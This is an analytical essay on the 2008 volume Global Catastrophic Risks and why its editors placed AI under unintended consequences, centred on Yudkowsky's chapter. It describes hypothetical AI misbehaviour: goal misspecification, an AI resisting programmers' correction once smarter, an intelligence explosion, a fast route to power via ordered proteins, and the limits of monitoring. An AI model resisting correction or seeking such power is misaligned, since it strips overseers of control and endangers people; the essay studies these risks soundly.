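# Artificial intelligence as a risk of unintended consequences in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

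## The 2008 book and its three kinds of risk

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* is a collection of essays about disasters large enough to harm people across the world. Bostrom, an ethicist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ćirković, an astrobiologist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, conceived the project in Oxford in 2004. Oxford University Press published the book in July 2008. Twenty-five authors, including the physicist Frank Wilczek and the American appeals judge Richard Posner, contributed to its 22 chapters. The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote the foreword.

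Different research communities had mostly studied asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and similar risks separately. The editors wanted them in one volume partly because their mechanisms overlap. A large impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all cool the climate by throwing soot and aerosols into the atmosphere. The editors also wanted the risks compared, because attention and money are scarce and people have to decide which risks to work on.

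Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence, one of the book's 22. The editors put it under "Risks from Unintended Consequences", between the chapters on pandemics and particle accelerators. They put nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology under "Risks from Hostile Acts". They never explain why they placed artificial intelligence in the first group.

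### What counts as a global catastrophe

The editors use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region of the world escapes it, but one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, does not. The editors leave the term vague between these two points and say they see no need for more precision yet.

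Later writers have defined catastrophe differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths as catastrophic, a toll within the range the editors left vague. It also counts severe disruption of the global social and political order, regardless of how many people die.

Global catastrophes have happened many times by the 2008 book's measure. The editors' examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

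An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct, or that its quality of life will be permanently and drastically lower than it could have been. Such a catastrophe would be worse than other global catastrophes and so far has no precedent. The editors place risks on a grid by scope, which runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, and by intensity, which runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells where the scope is at least global and the intensity at least endurable. Existential risks are those that are both trans-generational and terminal. The grid leaves out a third variable, probability. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) proposes a replacement for the grid, but however the risks are classified, nobody could recover from an existential catastrophe and use the experience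 to prevent another.

Neither definition refers to causes. A plague and a war that each kill 10 million people are both global catastrophes, whether or not anyone wanted the deaths. The editors use cause only to arrange the chapters.

### Thirteen chapters, three headings

Part I of the book gives background on the long-term future of the universe, cognitive biases, insurance, and public policy. Each chapter in the other three parts covers one risk.

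| Part | Chapter | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| II. Nature | 10 | Super-volcanoes | Rampino |
| | 11 | Comets and asteroids | Napier |
| | 12 | Supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, cosmic rays | Dar |
| III. Unintended consequences | 13 | Climate change | Frame and Allen |
| | 14 | Plagues and pandemics | Kilbourne |
| | 15 | Artificial intelligence | Yudkowsky |
| | 16 | Particle-accelerator experiments | Wilczek |
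| | 17 | Social collapse | Hanson |
| IV. Hostile acts | 18 | Nuclear war | Cirincione |
| | 19 | Nuclear terrorism | Ackerman and Potter |
| | 20 | Biotechnology | Nouri and Chyba |
| | 21 | Nanotechnology | Phoenix and Treder |
| | 22 | Totalitarianism | Caplan |

Part III groups AI with very different risks. Climate change comes from billions of people burning fuel, while the accelerator chapter concerns a handful of laboratories. Wilczek argues that the disasters people have imagined there are exceedingly unlikely. The editors included the chapter anyway, because even when experts think a risk is zero, it is worth checking how sure they can be.

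Robin Hanson's chapter on social collapse is odder still, since in his account collapse mostly makes other disasters worse, and these can include wars and terrorist attacks. The editors add that his argument does not apply to superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks) as Yudkowsky imagines it. In that case they expect either complete safety or complete doom, with few outcomes in between that a social collapse could make worse.

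Part IV, on hostile acts, also includes cases that don't fit its category. The editors give the example of January 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a missile from an American submarine, and Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes, with the nuclear suitcase open in front of him, to decide whether to fire back. A war that started this way would have been a mistake.

### "For convenience only"

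Bostrom and Ćirković write that the three-way division is "for convenience only" and that assigning a risk to a category is "often fairly arbitrary". They then challenge some of their own examples.

The editors call earthquake risk "a joint venture between Nature and Man". Plate tectonics cause earthquakes, which would happen even if there were no people, but the number of deaths depends on where people put their cities and how they build. If everyone lived in tents, or well away from fault lines and coasts, earthquakes would do little damage. Nuclear weapons are man-made, but the number of people they kill depends partly on wind, temperature and rain, which affect where the fallout lands and whether a firestorm starts.

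The editors' remaining example shows that a risk can change category over time. Starvation may once have been mainly a natural risk, caused by drought or a shortage of prey, but modern famines tend to follow from market failures, wars and social breakdown. The editors conclude that starvation is now at least as much a risk from unintended consequences or hostile acts as a natural one, without choosing between those two categories.

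The earthquake and the bomb both blur the distinction between natural and human-caused risks. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, takes the earthquake point much further. He divides a risk into the hazard (the source of danger), the exposure (who is in its way) and the vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). Plate tectonics create the earthquake's hazard, but human choices largely shape the exposure and vulnerability. Baum thinks there is even a case for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-caused catastrophes.

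Some researchers use the distinction between natural and human-caused risks to estimate probabilities. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, one formula gives its yearly probability as 1/(3*n*). Humanity has lasted about 200,000 years without natural extinction, so the formula gives a yearly probability of about two in a million. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, for which the same formula gives about four in a thousand. On this reasoning, natural risks look negligible beside human-caused ones. Baum objects that for most of those 200,000 years there was no global civilisation to collapse, so humanity's survival is little evidence of how the present one would cope with a super-eruption.

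AI is a human product, so people could dispute whether a catastrophe involving it would be unintended or deliberate, but not whether it would be natural. Of the editors' examples, only famine raises the same question, and they do not say how to decide such a case. A market failure and a siege can both starve a city, and a famine may involve some of each.

Seth Baum reviewed the book for *Risk Analysis* in 2009. He called the categories "fuzzy" and observed that risks often emerge from a mixture of intended and unintended acts, stating the difficulty more directly than the editors did. He still found the division helpful for organising the book, which seems fair. The placement of AI is, by itself, weak evidence of a theory about AI, because the editors warn that many placements are arbitrary and this may be one of them.

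### The placement they justify, and the one they don't

The editors explain why they placed the chapter on pandemics under unintended consequences, even though most infectious diseases arise, in some sense, from nature. They argue that both the evolution and the spread of pathogens depend heavily on human civilisation. Germs could spread worldwide only once travel routes connected the inhabited continents, and a highly contagious disease could now reach almost everywhere within days or weeks. Edwin Kilbourne, who wrote the chapter, adds that people and their habits are becoming more alike, which gives a single pathogen more hosts of the same kind. Mass-produced food has a similar effect, because one contaminated ingredient in a cake mix can reach customers all over a country.

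The book classes pandemics as unintended consequences because nobody wants one, but ordinary trade and travel make them more likely and larger. The editors make an exception for genetically engineered bioweapons, and Part IV covers deliberate biological attacks, so the book divides disease risks by whether someone intends the harm.

The book places AI under risks from unintended consequences. The editors discuss it directly after pandemics, and begin by saying that AI, unlike infectious disease, is not an ongoing or imminent catastrophe and that its seriousness is more controversial. They then summarise Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence could arrive suddenly and that its makers might give it the wrong goals or fail to give it the goals they meant. The editors use the phrase "unintended consequences" once, when they explain that the second failure could happen because the way the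 designers specify a target might have consequences they did not intend. They are describing a design fault there, and do not offer it as a reason for the chapter's place in the book, though it obviously suggests one.

The conclusion of their introduction does not give a general rationale either. They write that the likeliest global catastrophic risks all seem to come from human activity, and that the biggest ones are connected to its "foreseen and unforeseen" consequences, which covers both Part III and Part IV. When they name AI there, they group it with risks from the other side of their division. They list it with molecular manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) and totalitarianism among dangers that may grow over a somewhat longer time frame, and with biotechnology as well among dangers that researchers still understand poorly. Earlier in the introduction, they twice pair AI with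 nanotechnology as technologies whose dangers lie in the future, but they never say what separates the two.

Readers can therefore only infer why Bostrom and Ćirković put AI under unintended consequences, using Yudkowsky's chapter, the reason the editors give for where they placed pandemics, and their treatment of other technologies.

A survey from the same month suggests that they may not have seen a choice to make. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report what participants at an Oxford conference guessed about disasters before 2100. The median guesses for human extinction were 2% from engineered pandemics and 0.05% from natural ones, and 5% from nanotechnology weapons and 0.5% from nanotechnology accidents. AI had a single line, "Total killed by superintelligent AI", with a median of 5%. The poll was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to take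 the numbers with a grain of salt, but the form of the questions is more telling than the answers. The organisers asked separately about deliberate and accidental harm from nanotechnology, but not from AI. Their two pandemic categories differ in where the pathogen comes from, not in intent, since an engineered pathogen can also escape by mistake.

An unsigned review in *Disaster Prevention and Management*, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), summarized the AI risk as "hostile artificial intelligence run amok", which does not fully match the editors' categories. "Run amok" fits Part III, on unintended consequences, but "hostile" is closer to Part IV, which covers hostile acts by people.

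### Wider than accidents

Part III covers unintended consequences, a wider category than accidents. An unintended consequence is any harm that human action causes without anyone aiming at it, while an accident, in the usual sense, is harm from one system or project that does not do what its makers meant it to do. The editors define neither term, but Part III includes climate change, which would not count as an accident because a coal-fired power station that emits carbon dioxide is working as designed. Placing AI in Part III therefore does not imply that an AI catastrophe would start with a malfunction.

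Rees's foreword shows the difference, though he divides the subject in his own way. He begins with harm from humanity's collective impact, such as climate change and the loss of species, which he calls "threats without enemies". He then turns to what individuals and small groups will be able to do with new technology. Somebody might synthesise a lethal pathogen on purpose or by mistake, and he asks whether an interconnected society can protect itself against "error or terror" without giving up its diversity and individualism. "Error" here is close to "accident", and it arises from the same laboratory equipment as "terror". The foreword mentions AI only in passing, as possibly the last invention humans need ever make, and Rees does not put it on either side.

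Later classifications have divided the editors' middle category, unintended consequences, or done without it. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort human-caused risks by how many people it takes to trigger them and whether those people foresee and intend the harm. Harm that nobody foresees is an "unseen risk" if few people cause it and a "latent risk" if many do. Harm that people foresee but do not intend is an "accident risk" if few cause it and a "commons risk" if many do, after the tragedy of the commons, in which each party's reasonable behaviour adds up to damage for all. Deliberate harm is a "malicious" or "conflict" risk. The first four kinds would all fit under unintended consequences, but they need different remedies. Laboratory safety routines help prevent accidents but do little about a commons problem, which needs agreement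 among many parties. The paper suggests advanced AI as a possible unseen risk, along with nanotechnology, which the 2008 editors had filed under hostile acts.

Rees later helped write *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2018. It classifies risks by which critical systems a disaster would damage, how it would spread and why prevention or mitigation would fail, rather than by origin. *The AI risk repository* (2024) still classifies by intent, but it does so for each risk separately rather than for AI as a whole. It collects 1,725 potential AI risks from existing documents and codes 1,480 of them by the entity that causes the harm, whether the harm is intended and when it occurs.

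## The AI chapter: catastrophe from a mistaken design

Yudkowsky opens his chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Most of the harm he describes follows from that error, when somebody builds a powerful system expecting it to do one thing and it does another. He never mentions the book's three-way division, but his chapter is the best evidence for why the editors put AI under unintended consequences.

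Yudkowsky had worked out the argument well before the book appeared. His draft of the chapter, which his institute posted in Korean translation, is dated 31 August 2006. The printed text adds a remark about the state of the field in 2007.

### Capability and motive

The chapter's basic concept is the "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities and so produces coherent effects in the world. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost every arrangement of its atoms would be a useless heap, and producing a car by assembling them at random would take many times the age of the universe. The car's designers hit that small target deliberately. Natural selection is also an optimization process because it hits comparable targets, even though it has no mind.

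An observer can often predict where such a process will end up without knowing how it will get there. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, Yudkowsky cannot guess the turns, but he knows they will arrive at the airport. A weak chess player can likewise expect to lose to a strong opponent without foreseeing the moves. Both predictions depend on knowing the target. Someone who is wrong about the target will be wrong about the result, and a more capable system will reach the unwanted result more reliably.

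Yudkowsky thinks people often get the target wrong because they guess at other minds by consulting their own. This works for other humans, who share the same evolved machinery, but not for AI, because human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. To show that the habit is hard to break, he cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and still pictured it much as they would a person.

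Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, because the superintelligence would also have to want them. Pessimists commit the fallacy when they argue that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could, as do optimists who argue the same about curing diseases. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can predict what AIs in general will do, and he is not predicting that they will attack people. He concedes that dividing a system into capability and motive is a human way of looking at it, though a useful one.

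Engineers already deal with a similar difficulty. No general method can establish what an arbitrary computer program does, even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly. Chip makers still build reliable multipliers because they choose designs they understand. Civil engineers likewise assess a particular bridge design, not whether bridges in general stay up. Yudkowsky wants AI researchers to work in the same way and choose one design whose good effects they can justify in advance. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean both the knowledge they would need and an AI built with it, whose specified motives are good for humanity.

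Many people tell Yudkowsky this is impossible, since a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replies that they have again assumed that an AI able to do something would want to do it. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. An AI with good goals would have the same kind of reason to keep them. But an AI with bad goals would have just as much reason to resist anyone who tried to repair it.

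### Pressing the button

Yudkowsky writes that one path to global catastrophe is "someone pressing the button with a mistaken idea of what the button does". He imagines researchers who combine working algorithms until the result is intelligent, without any deep understanding of how it works. They believe it will be friendly, but they cannot say what would make it so, or even exactly what they mean by "friendly". He compares them to alchemists who wanted gold but did not know why their recipe should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Researchers who know that they cannot build a friendly AI can hold off, so the danger comes from falsely believing that they can.

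People may also build an AI without much caring what it does, because they don't think it is powerful enough to hurt them. Yudkowsky blames the everyday meaning of "intelligence", which brings to mind the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person. He wants people to think instead of the gap between humans and mice. Humans began with no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day drive tanks.

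Faster computers make the first mistake easier. Natural selection produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error, without any understanding, and the more computing power researchers have, the closer they can come to doing the same. But extra computing power does not obviously help them give an AI good motives. They could therefore succeed at building an AI and fail at making it Friendly, the one combination Yudkowsky calls unacceptable. He jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

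### Building the wrong thing

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways an attempt at Friendly AI can fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so they could succeed completely and still not help anyone. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its builders think, because they have misunderstood their own code. He calls the categories informal and fuzzy, and a single project could fail in both ways.

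His example of philosophical failure is the communism of the late nineteenth century. Its early advocates were mostly idealists who expected workers to have shorter hours, more money and happier lives, and they did not have Soviet Russia as a warning. He concludes that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, or even unusually stupid". Those who attribute every tragedy to evil or stupidity will look at themselves, find neither, and decide that they could never cause one.

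Yudkowsky then imagines a programmer who writes a favourite political system, such as communism or libertarianism, into a powerful AI. The programmer holds a factual belief, that the system will make people happier and richer, and a value judgement, that this would be good. A well-made AI could correct the factual belief. An AI built before Copernicus, for example, would eventually have stopped believing that the Sun circled the Earth, provided its programmers had taught it to reason from evidence. But a programmer who writes in the political system itself has turned a means into an end, and no later evidence about its effects will make the AI reconsider. Yudkowsky returned to this point in a blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he calls it "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about Friendly AI.

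The example fits the editors' heading of "unintended consequences" better than it would fit the word "accident", because an AI that imposed a bad political system would be working as designed, just as a coal-fired power station is. But the fit is somewhat imperfect. The programmer doesn't intend the misery that follows, but does intend to impose the system on everyone else, and people who never wanted it might reasonably call that a hostile act. Yudkowsky adds that power corrupted the communists and that "other motives came into play", so by then not all the harm came from honest error.

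He doubts that a pure philosophical failure is likely. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an earlier paper on what goals to give an AI, he argues that people careless enough to choose foolish goals will usually botch the programming too. He thinks the system they built would usually kill everyone. If they somehow got the programming right, the result might instead resemble the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from danger and distress but disregard their liberty.

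### Tanks and smiling faces

The chapter illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, so they collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the rest, and it classified every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

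Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report of it. It is therefore an illustration rather than evidence, although he says that people who build neural networks do have to guard against this kind of failure. The researchers in the story were careful to test the network on photographs it had never seen, but this did not help because the new photographs had the same hidden flaw.

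Yudkowsky applies the lesson to a proposal that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published in 2001. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that the more intelligent machines were rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained on smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley as a smile. A superintelligence that ran on such a network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

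Nobody would notice the fault at first, because a young AI can make people smile only by doing the tasks its makers give it. Once it can manufacture things at the molecular scale, it has a far easier way to produce what its network classifies as smiles. Yudkowsky answers the objection that a superintelligence would know its makers didn't mean this. He says that nobody gives the AI its code to review and send back if it looks wrong. "The code is the AI", and it will act on what its makers meant only if they wrote code that makes it do so. Even an attempt to write such code could go wrong, since an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewrite their brains to make them perfectly satisfied.

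### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard read a draft and disagreed strongly. In an email of 5 June 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*, he complained that Yudkowsky had described the failure of somebody else's neural network and attributed it to him. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would not be fooled by a smiley face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. A later forum post, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calls this view the majority lay opinion.

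Yudkowsky first replied, in an email of 6 June 2006, that the problem affects supervised learning in general (training a system on examples that people have labelled), not just the army's network. He gave his fullest answer in a second email on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a face, but said this did not mean it would sort them the way its makers wanted. The tank network could distinguish any photograph from any other, but it could not learn from the photographs which feature its makers cared about. The same pictures with the same labels would have served equally well to train a detector of cloudy weather, and researchers who wanted one would have been annoyed if the network had learned to detect tanks. A network the size of a planet, trained on the same examples, would have failed in the same way.

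The faces raise the same difficulty. Suppose the makers label three smiles as good examples and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones. Later the AI comes across molecular smileys, which don't closely resemble any of the training examples. The labels are consistent with either counting them as smiles or excluding them. Even a more intelligent AI could not tell which rule the makers had in mind unless they had already given it further information that identifies the rule.

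By 2004 Hibbard had dropped the idea of fixing the recogniser in advance. In his newer design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. Another set would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness that the first set recognised. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because the AI might treat tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. The printed chapter still quotes the 2001 article, partly because the editors had asked Yudkowsky to cite named people for the views he attacked. A footnote describes the newer design and refers readers to both men's replies.

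Yudkowsky seems right on the central point, that an AI could know what its makers meant and still have no motive to act on it, so a brilliant machine could have a foolish goal. But Hibbard also asked him to show in general that reinforcement learning (training by reward) must fail, either at producing intelligence or at producing friendliness, and he did not. He replied that explaining a model of intelligence is very difficult and that he had other work to do. His examples show how a trained system could acquire the wrong goal without anyone noticing, but not how likely this is or whether a richer course of training would prevent it.

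### Why nobody could correct the mistake

Yudkowsky thinks the makers of a badly designed AI might not get the chance to spot the fault and fix it, because an AI that can improve its own code becomes better at making further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Sceptics often answer that AI research has always been slow. To show how a fast event can follow slow research, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, taking most of the details from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb.

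In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Whether the pile could sustain a chain reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes through the neutrons it releases. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December, with rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next day they pulled out the last rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each step until mid-afternoon, when *k* reached 1.0006 and Fermi announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing.

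He let the pile run for 28 minutes, while its radiation doubled every two minutes. The arithmetic depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes. For every 100 fissions, 242 neutrons emerge almost at once, within about 0.0001 seconds, and another 1.58 arrive about ten seconds later on average. The few late ones raise the average to roughly a tenth of a second. Two minutes therefore contain about 1,200 generations, and

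1.0006^1,200 ≈ 2.05

which is the doubling that Fermi's team observed. (The figures actually give an average nearer 0.065 seconds, which would make the doubling time a little over one minute, so Yudkowsky's sum is only approximate.) If *k* had been 0.9994, the radiation would have halved over the same 1,200 generations.

The late neutrons also made the pile controllable. They were about 0.65% of the total, while *k* exceeded 1 by only 0.06%, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. Had the pile reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every 1,200 generations, or about every tenth of a second. In Fermi's 28 minutes, it had time to double 14 times, an increase of about 16,000 times. At the faster rate, the same increase would have taken less than two seconds.

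Yudkowsky compares fissions to the improvements an AI makes to itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, progress fades away, but if it leads to 1.0006, progress compounds. Researchers could approach this threshold as steadily as Fermi's team added layers, and learn almost nothing from their slow pace about what would happen after they crossed it. His second example is human evolution. Selection pressure on early humans was fairly steady for millions of years and their brains grew gradually, but at some point humans went from caves to skyscrapers very quickly.

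Events after the threshold might also happen at machine speed. Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagines such a mind ordering custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories and using them to start building molecular machinery, all within about a week, which would give it about 19,500 years of thinking time. He stresses that this is only one path he thought of, and that a superintelligence might find a better one.

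Speed makes a fault like the one in the tank story more dangerous. While an AI is less capable than its programmers, they can change its code without its consent, but the fault does not show. By the time the fault appears, the AI may resist correction and, if it is smarter than the programmers, would probably succeed. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any plan that relies on monitoring the AI, threatening it with military force or controlling its reward button. He does not object to such measures as extra precautions, but thinks the only indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

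The reactor shows that a threshold of this kind can exist, but it gives no evidence that self-improving AI has one. Every neutron in the pile encountered much the same uranium, whereas an AI might find each improvement harder than the last, which would bring its equivalent of *k* below 1. Yudkowsky calls the comparison loose. He thinks sharp jumps in intelligence are likely but admits that he cannot calculate the odds. The pile was also not a mistaken design. Fermi had a theory good enough to predict which layer would make it critical, and Yudkowsky complains that AI researchers have no comparable theory.

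### A case for the editors' placement

The following argument would justify classifying AI as a risk from unintended consequences. It is a reconstruction, since neither Yudkowsky nor the editors set it out in this form.

1. To commit a hostile act, people need a tool that they can direct.
2. Nobody yet knows how to direct a superintelligence.
3. Anyone who builds one without that knowledge, for good or bad purposes, will get a result they did not choose.
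4. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would therefore be an unintended consequence.

The chapter supports the second step at length. Yudkowsky reports that in 2007 AI researchers did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem, though he notes a few exceptions, including a section in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook. He also doubts that the leading techniques suit the task. Users cannot see how neural networks reach their decisions. Evolutionary programming, which breeds code by random variation and selection, produces code that usually does what people ask under the conditions they tested, but may also do something else. His nightmare is that researchers perfect a set of powerful methods and then find that none of them can produce a Friendly AI.

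The clearest support for the third step comes from the 2004 paper. People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and that an AI written by well-meaning university researchers with venture capital would fill it with something equally useless, such as smiley faces. Neither group would achieve its aims. "The outcome is exactly the same," he wrote, and he thought the researchers were far more likely to build an AI first.

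In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky never considers what a builder who wanted a catastrophe would do. He mentions "malicious replicators", but in a scenario about nanotechnology. He repeats the familiar objection that banning a technology leaves it only to outlaws, and he mentions "defectors" when discussing strategies that need everyone to cooperate. He also says that most AI researchers will not want to make unFriendly AIs, which leaves open that a few might.

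In the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes, neither the AI nor its builders would act out of malice. He uses "hostile AI" to refer to the machine, not the people who made it, but he does not imagine that it hates anyone. An unFriendly AI would destroy people because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

The argument would also explain why the 2008 Oxford survey did not separate deliberate from accidental deaths in its question about AI, since there is little point in the distinction if nobody can direct a superintelligence.

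### Where the argument fails

The first step is too strong. A conqueror has to direct his weapon because he wants to be alive and in charge afterwards, but someone who wants everybody dead does not. If a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, such a person could commit a hostile act by building one carelessly and get the intended result. Al-Qaeda's programmers are a poor test of this case because Yudkowsky credits them with hopes for the future of Islam.

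The argument also covers only superintelligence as Yudkowsky describes it. People can direct weaker systems, and they have since used them for hostile ends, including an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025. Yudkowsky himself describes a period when the programmers are still cleverer than the AI and can alter it as they please, and nothing would stop them from using it against others then. There would be little time for such misuse if an AI went from ordinary to overwhelming in a few weeks, as he thinks it might, but if that took years, misuse could do great damage before anyone built a superintelligence. The case for classing AI as a risk of unintended consequences therefore depends partly on the fast jump, which is one of the least certain parts of the chapter.

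The argument no longer holds once somebody learns to direct a superintelligence. Yudkowsky says it would be very good if humanity could create a powerful optimization process "with a particular target". But a method for choosing good targets might work equally well for bad ones, so research that prevented the unintended catastrophe could make a deliberate one possible.

Hibbard thought people should already be worrying about this side of the problem. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he said Yudkowsky's institute had made a "fundamental error" in failing to recognise the importance of politics in making AI safe. He repeated the criticism in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), this time against the section of the 2004 paper that discusses al-Qaeda. During their exchange over the chapter, Yudkowsky remarked that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly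 AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem and politics as the main one. Their quarrel over smiley faces therefore bears on where the book places AI. If Hibbard was right and directing a superintelligence is fairly easy, the larger question is who will direct it and for what purpose, and the editors could as well have put AI among the hostile acts.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if terrorists solved the technical problem. He supposes that anyone capable of it would have to be unusually careful and afraid of their own mistakes. Such people might not trust themselves to write their present beliefs into the machine. They might adopt his own proposal and have the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. This hopeful thought experiment assumes that people who are careful about technical work will also be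 cautious about moral questions. Yudkowsky also imagines a man called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. When Yudkowsky asks whether rival AI projects would have anything to fight over, he first filters out "all the AI projects run by Dennises".

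## Biotechnology and nanotechnology: why these went under hostile acts

If the editors put AI under unintended consequences because nobody could direct it, they should have put technologies that people can direct in a different category. Biotechnology and nanotechnology are test cases for this explanation. Both promise large benefits and could cause a disaster through malice or error, and the editors put both under hostile acts. They don't explain these placements either, but the two chapters contain enough evidence to work out why intent weighed more for these technologies.

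### Disease in two places

The book covers disease twice, in Kilbourne's chapter on pandemics in Part III and in Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba's chapter on biotechnology in Part IV. Kilbourne gives man-made viruses only a few short paragraphs and refers readers to the later chapter.

Neither chapter fits entirely within the book's division between unintended consequences and hostile acts. Kilbourne mentions the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which caused 17 illnesses and five deaths. He sets them aside because the toxins in such attacks do not propagate, not because the sender meant to kill. Nouri and Chyba list four kinds of biological risk: natural disease, secret state weapons programmes, attacks by groups or individuals, and laboratory accidents. Only the weapons programmes and the attacks are plainly hostile.

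They also point out that infectious disease kills about 14 million people a year, while there have been very few modern acts of biological terrorism. Using controls strict enough to hamper medical research to prevent a hypothetical attack could therefore lead to many deaths. Judged by deaths so far, the chapter would be mainly about natural disease, and it is in Part IV only because of what people may do with biotechnology in future.

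The book treats accidents a little inconsistently. Nouri and Chyba define biological security as protection against "natural or intentional outbreaks", which leaves out accidents, but soon afterwards they list accidents among the risks. They describe a researcher in Taipei who caught SARS without knowing it and then travelled to a conference in Singapore. Ninety people went into quarantine, though nobody else seems to have caught the disease. Nouri and Chyba also worry that many laboratories will be able to make dangerous organisms without the expensive equipment needed to contain them. The editors drop this concern in their conclusion, where they describe the risk as biotechnology "misused for terrorism or perhaps war".

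### The mousepox experiment

The chapter's best-known case began as a pest-control project. Australian researchers wanted to make mice infertile, so they altered a mousepox virus in the hope that the animals' immune systems would attack their own eggs. The virus suppressed the immune response instead and killed the mice, including some with natural resistance. It also killed vaccinated mice. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, puts the death rate among those at 50%. (The editors' introduction says that the researchers were trying to control rabbits.)

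Nobody intended the mousepox result. Nouri and Chyba discuss it in a chapter on hostile acts because they feared that the published work could help someone make smallpox, the human counterpart of mousepox, deadlier and more resistant to vaccines.

The accident itself killed only mice. To turn it into a human catastrophe, somebody would have to apply the finding to a different virus and then release that virus or let it escape. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, the makers of a badly designed superintelligence cause the catastrophe when they switch it on, and no later hostile act is needed.

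Bostrom had used the case in much the same way. He cites it to show that researchers can create dangerous viruses unintentionally, but he includes it in an entry that opens with "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" making a doomsday virus. He is most worried that the work soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

The controls that Nouri and Chyba discuss are meant to stop discoveries from reaching people who would misuse them. The US National Research Council wanted closer scrutiny of certain experiments when scientists applied for funding, during the work, and before publication. John Steinbruner and his colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed an international authority to oversee the most dangerous research. Nouri and Chyba concede that such a system would probably miss a determined terrorist group. But they think terrorists would be more likely to copy published work than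 to do pioneering research, so supervising honest scientists could still deprive terrorists of ideas.

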